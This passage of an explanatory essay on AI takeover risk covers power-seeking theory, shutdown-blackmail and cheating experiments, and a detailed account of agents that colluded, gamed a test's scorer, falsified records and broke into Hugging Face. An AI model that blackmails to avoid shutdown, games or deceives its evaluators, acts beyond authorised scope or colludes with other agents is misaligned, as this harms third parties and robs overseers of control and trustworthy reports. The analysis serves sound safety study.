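Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible in a slow takeoff. He thinks one company could probably gain one if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If so, his correction weakens the original argument less than he thought, because a lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time shrinks.

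### What narrows a lead

Rivals can read the leader's published research, hire its staff, buy access to its products and steal its secrets. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to stop its early industrial technology from leaking abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. A company has fewer people to watch than a country does, but its most valuable secret may fit on a few portable drives.

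Theft does not always close the gap at once. Bostrom thought that even a project that closely monitored the leader might need months to change its approach. When one reader of Grace's summary asked why the thief wouldn't just run the stolen code, another replied that a rival might take time to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Stolen weights would be easier to use than stolen research, but the leader would still have the people who knew how to build the next model.

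Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer the best public evidence of how quickly abilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release.

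Other measurements give similar figures. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on task length to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

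The lag is often longer in computer hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute was less confident in the seven-month figure, which came from a few simulated attacks on networks.

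Some of these lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months might actually be seven or eight.

The gap between countries is about as large. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months.

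At present, these lags correspond to modest ratios in the length of tasks that models can handle. That length is doubling about every three months, so a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 40 percent as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long. The leader's closest competitor may also be another company with closed models, which would trail the leader by less than the best open model does.

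Downloading a large model is easier than using it. One version of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Needing that much hardware would stop most individuals from running the model, but not a government or a large company.

### What widens a lead

The measured lags are between models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, keeping their discoveries for their own research while still drawing on everyone else's. If they also stopped releasing their best models, open models could catch up with the last public release, and the published lag would fall to zero even as the gap to the unreleased models grew.

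Computing power is another source of advantage, and it is harder to steal than software. If the leader has twice as many chips as its rival and software that is four times as efficient, it can run eight times as much AI labour. If the software leaked, this advantage would fall to a factor of two, and the rival would have to buy or build more chips to remove the rest. A company that sells access to its models could also move chips from serving customers to research, which would speed up its next improvement.

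Kokotajlo's review adds that a known leader attracts talent and investment, that more customers provide more data, and that large companies can lobby for regulations that hinder competitors. Each of these advantages becomes more valuable as AI does more research, because a better system also builds its successor sooner.

A company that keeps its best technology secret instead of selling it gives up revenue, and competitors that sell theirs can spend the proceeds on more chips. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might have seen a chance to seize power but probably shouldn't have kept writing secret. A company can recover some of the revenue by selling its model's answers while keeping the weights and methods to itself. A government can keep its technology secret with even less loss of funding, because it can tax an economy that AI is making richer. Christiano doubted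 that a company could get far ahead of all others, but he accepted that a major power might eventually pull ahead of other powers and win a war easily.

The projects in second to tenth place could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would struggle to share its research, because AI progress depended mainly on a few gifted people talking face to face. That argument is weaker now that so much depends on chips, which allies can pool. But the coalition would still have to keep its joint discoveries from the leader, which is hard for a group with many members. If it succeeded, it might become the dominant project itself.

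### Rival AIs as checks or as allies

Even if nobody gains a decisive lead, people are safe only if the AIs restrain one another. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a way to do this in a 2007 talk, part of which a reader of Grace's summary transcribed. He said humans probably couldn't monitor AIs that thought faster than they did, "but AIs could monitor AIs". He imagined many AIs and people living under a kind of constitution, where each AI would have an interest in stopping any other that broke the rules.

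There are reasons to expect this to work. AIs with different aims would compete for the same chips and energy, so a takeover by one would usually be a loss for the others. An AI plotting a takeover would also have to reveal its intentions to possible accomplices, any of which might report it. If people could verify such reports and rewarded them, an AI might gain more from reporting a plot than from joining it.

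But the AIs might do better by cooperating with one another than by protecting people. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo describes a coup in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to defect and form a coalition that governs in place of humans. They wouldn't need to agree about everything. The great powers around 1910 had conflicting interests and prevented one another from conquering the world, but they still ruled most of Africa and much of Asia as colonies. AIs might likewise keep one another in check while dividing up what belongs to people.

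The constitution could become the basis of an alliance. Bostrom describes a self-enforcing moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough agents follow it and can detect violations, the remaining agents have a selfish reason to join. Such a code might achieve what Omohundro wanted if it protects people, but if it protects only AIs, it would unite them against everyone else.

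Whether AIs keep one another in check may depend on how closely they are related. When a company sells one model to many competing businesses and governments, it spreads power among human owners but doesn't create independent AIs. If the model has a hidden fault, every copy has it. Ord warns that a misaligned AI could corrupt its successors, in which case AIs that appear to be rivals could share an aim inherited from a common ancestor.

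The agents that coordinated during the Hugging Face break-in all came from one developer, so their behaviour is only weak evidence that competing companies' AIs would act together. A monitor from a separate line of models is therefore likely to be a better safeguard than another copy of the same model. But the similarity in training methods that worries Amodei could make that monitor less independent than it appears.

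## Why an AI might act against people without being told to

A system far ahead of its rivals harms nobody unless it uses its lead. People who expect it to do so even under a well-meaning owner usually reason in four steps:

1. Intelligence does not determine aims, so a very intelligent AI could pursue almost anything.
2. Training shapes what an AI does, and may leave it with an aim that its developers did not intend.
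3. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any aim.
4. People hold the resources and can switch the AI off, so a capable enough AI has a reason to act against them.

Much of the dispute is about how far the third step supports the fourth.

### Intelligence does not fix aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the first step in the argument the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow illustrates the idea with a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

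The thesis is only about what is possible. A nurse could have almost any hobby, but it doesn't follow that nurses' aims at work are random. Gallow raises two doubts about drawing a stronger conclusion from the thesis, though he sets them aside for the sake of argument. First, most technology works without wanting anything, and a machine that manages someone's finances or directs air traffic might too. Second, an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than anything else.

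The first doubt is weaker if "wanting", like "pursuing", refers only to behaviour, because an agent that tries another route whenever one fails already wants an outcome in that sense. The second doubt is harder to answer because it depends on what training does.

### How training can produce an unintended aim

Developers can't write an aim directly into a neural network. They score what the network does, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If two different aims would lead to the same behaviour during training, the scores don't distinguish between them.

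Sometimes the score an AI is trained to maximize is wrong, which researchers call reward mis-specification. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick. It learned to turn the red brick on its end instead.

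In other cases, known as goal misgeneralisation, the score is right but the system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. One agent learned to open chests with keys and came to pursue the keys as well, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as it could in places that had plenty of them, and it cut down the forest when researchers moved it to new surroundings.

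Anyone watching these games can see what went wrong, but the aims of a large model are much harder to discover. Researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside the model, and a system with an unwanted aim might have reason to conceal it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often leads to useful results, which people reward. If people penalise only the power-seeking they notice, they may train a system to seek power discreetly.

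Thorstad accepts that training will go somewhat wrong but denies that this is enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He argues that an AI would need a much larger fault to endanger humanity. It might count the disempowerment of people as far less bad than it is, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm to people, which he calls rapid swamping.

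### How a harmless task can lead to conflict

The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says of survival that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". In 2008, Omohundro had reached conclusions similar to Bostrom's.

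Russell also gave a well-known example in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and proposed millions of compounds, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test them.

People would become an obstacle to an AI that aimed only to find cures quickly. At first, their interests and the AI's aim coincide. The AI needs computing power and laboratory time, and a hospital gladly provides them. The conflict begins when someone proposes to pause the project for a safety review. A paused system finds no cures, so if speed is all that counts, the review is a delay to avoid, just as a broken freezer would be.

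Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 90 percent chance of finding a cure if it runs without interruption, but there is a one-in-three chance that its reviewers will shut it down for good. Its chance of success is then 60 percent. Secretly copying itself to other computers would raise that to 85 percent, allowing for the risk of failure. An AI that counts only the chance of a cure would make the copy. But if it also counts deceiving its overseers as a loss equal to 30 percentage points, copying is worth only 55, less than the 60 from accepting review, so the AI accepts it. The argument for danger depends on the AI giving that loss too little weight or none.

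Whether an AI has reason to gather resources or resist shutdown also depends on its task. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The AI would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, but only until it delivered the milk. Resources and lasting freedom from interference are useful mainly for aims that are difficult, open-ended or far in the future.

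### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses the possible objection that the third step projects human ambition onto machines by replacing the psychology with mathematics. It models the world as a finite set of states. In each state, an agent collects a reward that depends on the state and chooses an action that leads to another state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so as to collect as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

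The power of a state is how well an optimal agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward in every state is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can move to the better of two states and remain there, the power is 2/3. With ten states to choose from, it is 10/11, so power in this sense increases with the number of options the agent has.

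Most goals favour staying switched on. For example, a very patient agent that can settle in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown, will choose the state with the highest reward. If we assign ten different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments, and an optimal agent avoids it in the rest.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for a patient player not to die at once, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

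"Most" here refers to a count of rearrangements, not the probability that a developer will end up with one of them. The theorems also assume that the agent behaves optimally and can see the complete state of its world, and that the world has the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when such agents disempower others.

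*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops several of these assumptions. Its result covers agents that look at a few random plans and pick the best, and some that settle for a good enough outcome. It requires the process producing the behaviour to be "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, redirects the agent towards a different outcome. If far more outcomes require the agent to stay on than to shut down, most settings will keep it on. This largely answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but the result is still about how many settings lead to this behaviour.

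### Why the theorems may not predict behaviour

Thorstad thinks that counting how many rearrangements of an agent's values favour a behaviour reveals little about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Rearranging his values would produce someone who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would produce many more rearrangements that favour crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. He expects the same of a superintelligence that has learned from reasonably good data. The comparison is a fair criticism of the theorems, but it doesn't establish that training works as well as an upbringing, which is the point in dispute.

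He also shows that the count of states can be manipulated. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep or does something equally harmless. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland amount to much the same thing, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theorems to make a forecast, because the forecast would depend on how finely somebody had chosen to divide the world into states.

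The theorems also concern behavior less extreme than takeover. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third leads to catastrophe. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Resistance to shutdown does not establish the third claim either, though it would still be a loss of control.

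Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks, that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. A bias here means only that the agent is more likely to choose an option than if it picked at random. With ten options, any probability above 10 percent would count. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

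Part of Gallow's explanation is that having something is different from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply relies on an unstated assumption about the superintelligence's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as a guilty conscience. But the chance of failure is also a drawback, by his own account, and greater ability would reduce it for almost any set of desires.

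Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow himself describes an exception. If an agent wants only to press the left-hand button, and pressing it changes what the agent wants, the best way for the agent to achieve its goal also changes that goal.

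Turner now criticizes his own first paper. On his website, turntrout, he writes that it strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system tries to obtain. Reward is a signal that changes the weights during training, and the finished system may pursue something else. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, though he prefers the 2022 sequel and still likes the theorems. In September 2024 he wrote that he no longer felt so pessimistic about technical alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

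His correction means that a theorem about reward functions can't be applied directly to the aims of a trained system. It does not make trained systems safe, though. The agent that collected keys did the wrong thing because it was not pursuing its reward.

The arguments that AI would seek power support only a modest tendency. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, but accepts that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than another, so the tendency can't be used to predict what an agent will do in them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), researchers have proved or measured power-seeking only in formal models and simple grid-based simulations. It is still an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss.

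### Language models and the opposing case

The cancer example depends on an AI that takes its instructions absurdly literally. Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed things up, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. Systems trained on vast amounts of human writing learn what people mean by a request and what they would object to. Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as training covers more kinds of situation, and he finds that no known example comes close to the degree of error required for a catastrophe.

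Amodei makes a related argument from Anthropic's research. The theoretical case assumes an AI with a single narrow goal and no scruples about how to achieve it. He writes that in practice models pick up many humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these personalities more than it creates a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. Such a model could pursue an ambitious aim as most people do, through lawful work and persuasion.

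The usual reply, which Rendall and colleagues gave about moral truths, is that an AI can know what is right and still not act on it. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of what it knows but weaker evidence of how it would act, because a model gives up nothing by describing the right choice. Thorstad's test undermines Russell's version of the story, in which the AI misunderstands the request. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the AI understands the request but training has given it a different aim.

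Another reply is that AI systems are changing. Many of today's systems may have no stable aim that outlasts a task. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found little empirical evidence of power-seeking, and suggested that models were not yet capable or goal-directed enough to show it. Developers have since worked hard to make models more capable and goal-directed, because customers want agents that can finish long projects. Amodei notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. Later versions of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cite a finding that, among language models playing games, those with extra training to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

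A small mismatch may also matter more as ability grows. In the earlier example, copying itself raised the AI's chance of a cure by 25 points, but its reluctance to deceive people was worth 30, so it did not copy itself. Suppose instead that the AI values the number of cures, and that greater ability makes the gain from deception ten times as large. The gain is now 250 and the reluctance is still 30, so the AI deceives its overseers even though nobody has changed its values. This is called rapid swamping, and it could happen to a system that had passed every test at a lower level of ability.

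The calculation works only if the AI's reluctance is a fixed amount that it weighs against everything else. An AI that treated deceiving its overseers as forbidden, or whose concern for people grew with the stakes, would not act against people, however much it stood to gain. Many people would likewise refuse to rob a bank, however much money it held. The risk then depends on whether training can instil such restraint, and whether it would hold in situations that no one could test beforehand.

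Amodei rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He worries instead that training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of them will be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude from reading about ethics that humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals. It might decide that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else. It might even have a personality that seeks power for its own sake. None of this requires instrumental convergence, so refuting the theorems would not remove the worry. His argument also gives no way to calculate how likely a disaster is.

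### Experiments on shutdown and cheating

Controlled experiments can show whether models do harmful things when someone threatens their operation. In one that Amodei describes, researchers told Anthropic's Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Leading models from all the other major developers often did the same. Amodei gives no percentages, so "sometimes" could mean anything from rarely to regularly.

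The blackmail fits the prediction that an AI will protect its continued operation, but it doesn't show why the model acted. The model may have worked out that it could not complete its task once it was off. It may equally have continued the scene as a thriller would, since human writing has many threatened characters who turn to blackmail. The remedy depends on the cause, because better examples in training might stop a model from imitating such characters, but the reasoning that it must survive to achieve its goal could reappear with any new goal.

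Critics object that such experiments are contrived, because researchers build a situation in which bad behaviour is the obvious next move and then express surprise when it occurs. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognise only afterwards, and he cites an experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks Claude had concluded that it was a "bad person". The wider bad behaviour stopped when researchers instead asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, to help them find flaws in the environments.

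Compared with the blackmail case, that experiment is better evidence that ordinary training can produce faults nobody intended. It also suggests that developers can fix these faults once they find them. Neither experiment measures how often models behave harmfully in normal use, where few users threaten to shut them down and models would gain nothing from blackmail in most tasks.

A contrived setting could also make a model look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release safety tests as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In 2025 Anthropic researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it would believe no one was evaluating it, and its behaviour became more misaligned.

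## What AI agents did without orders in 2026

Researchers set up the blackmail and cheating experiments to see how a model would behave. A much larger, unplanned case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents for hacking skill when they found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models. OpenAI could also remove non-public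 information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The analysis is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records what an agent did and its chain of thought, which is text a model generates before it acts that resembles a person thinking aloud. Any claim about what an agent believed or wanted rests on these records.

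### The assignment

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to extract a secret piece of data, the "flag". The instructions allowed only that flaw and counted any other method as a failure. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and gave some agents enough computing budget to work for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

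According to the test's creators, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks had no solution because the specified flaw gave no route to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

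### From a request for help to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were fetching software from the same internal store. It left a request for help where they could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board, and by the end of 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right answer to any task without solving it. Submitting those answers would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents had obtained each flag. But the agents had read the academic paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would make this check, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

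The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed on parts of them. Some agents tried to swap the software they had to attack for an easier target, and others tried to tamper with the scoring program or the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents made the record show a false result for a command, though the investigators found only small and obvious trials of this trick. A few agents ended their own runs early, giving up their remaining chance of passing, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked.

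The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents expected the company's servers to hold records of other runs of the test, which might reveal how the scoring program worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to make the company's servers disclose files, and that afternoon another agent began running commands on them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

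A large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of its research computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it linked its agents to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

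### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining:

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computing resources that many agents could use | 66 |
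| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scoring program or get its code. For about 30, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

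OpenAI instead calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, much as it did in July. In both accounts, the agents aimed to get a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues concede that the two motives were often hard to separate. But the difference matters for oversight because an agent that steals an answer leaves the examiner alone, whereas most of these agents aimed to deceive or take control of it.

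The numbers are rough. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model's chain of thought may also not reflect what drives its behaviour. The broad conclusion is more reliable than the figures, because the agents' messages and actions also point to the scoring program.

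### Whether the agents registered that the attack was off limits

In July, before either report came out, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The transcripts contradict the first claim. One agent wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the assigned server. Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the break-in was an intended part of the test.

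Some agents held back. At least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. One agent in a group that was hacking other people's computers proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent in the group vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed.

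Agents' doubts about whether they were allowed to act rarely changed the outcome. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had permission to attack only its assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some dismissed it as not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

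The agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics.

The July agents' behaviour is stronger evidence than GPT-4o's answers in Thorstad's test, where the model had nothing at stake. The agents had something to lose by making the right choice, and most of those that recognised the attack as out of bounds took part anyway.

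### What people did and failed to do

No government or criminal directed the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The attack does not meet the test for misuse, because a well-meaning controller with the same skill would have had the same problem. The danger came from the AI itself, because an AI that did exactly what OpenAI wanted would have stayed within its assignment.

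OpenAI's choices still determined how far the agents got. The company had built a system that monitors chains of thought for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and software controls that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with both in place, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

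According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The technical report gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another.

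OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made such behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the site did not allow. It took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training rewarded this too. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed forbidden systems during one training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

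These findings support the Breakthrough Journal essay's view that the agents used tactics they had learned in training. They are also a large example of reward mis-specification.

### Other cases and later corrections

The incident prompted other companies to disclose cases of their own. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta later said their own AI systems had gone rogue. Wijk and colleagues say improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

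The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own tests, so at least 84 percent of the runs had none. That figure is more informative than a list of incidents because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. It can't be applied to ordinary use, though, since a hacking test gives a model both the tools and a reason to break into things. The rise in reported cases after July is weak evidence that the behaviour became more common, because companies had started looking for it.

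OpenAI has revised its description of the incident. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI also said that incidents involving the UK institute and the testing firm Irregular were separate, and that its Astra model was not involved. However, the technical report states that another model in Astra's family took part in the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

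In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with updates through September, OpenAI says it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It still ranked the attack as the most severe activity of this kind that it had found from its models.

### Careless engineering or the predicted danger

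In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to saying that an AI agent acted on its own, because he thinks this treats a machine as a person and diverts blame from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he says, and he argues that the system followed the instructions in its prompt. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

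The August reports support much of what Cools says about the company, but not his claim about the prompt. Although OpenAI had asked for complex attacks, it had also told each agent which flaw to use, and the agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. Cools was speaking in July, before these details were public.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, draws the opposite lesson in the same article. He says that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI carried out the hack "all by itself". He compares the test to telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the door for the weekend, and returning to find the student gone. By that comparison, the people who set up the test also bear considerable blame. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about agents that can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

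Both sides can accept almost all the same facts. The agents were trying to pass a test and bore no malice towards Hugging Face. Cools concludes that the company should answer for what happened. But the argument that AI might act against people does not depend on AI having malice or a will of its own. The argument is that a system will do harm when people or their property stand between it and a harmless goal, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. Careless engineering also fits this argument, because a developer's mistakes are one way a system could acquire an unwanted aim.

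The agents' behaviour fits part of the theory of instrumental goals. They gathered credentials, computing resources and internet access because these were useful for many purposes, and OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought them for the group. But the agents did not consistently try to survive. One agent, considering whether to end its run for the benefit of the others, wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It seems to have valued continuing to run only while that could still help it pass, much like Gallow's milk-fetching superintelligence.

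Neither report shows that the agents had a lasting aim to gain power. The agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the software it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although it still had access that an agent seeking power for its own sake would have valued. This is weak evidence against such an aim, because the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

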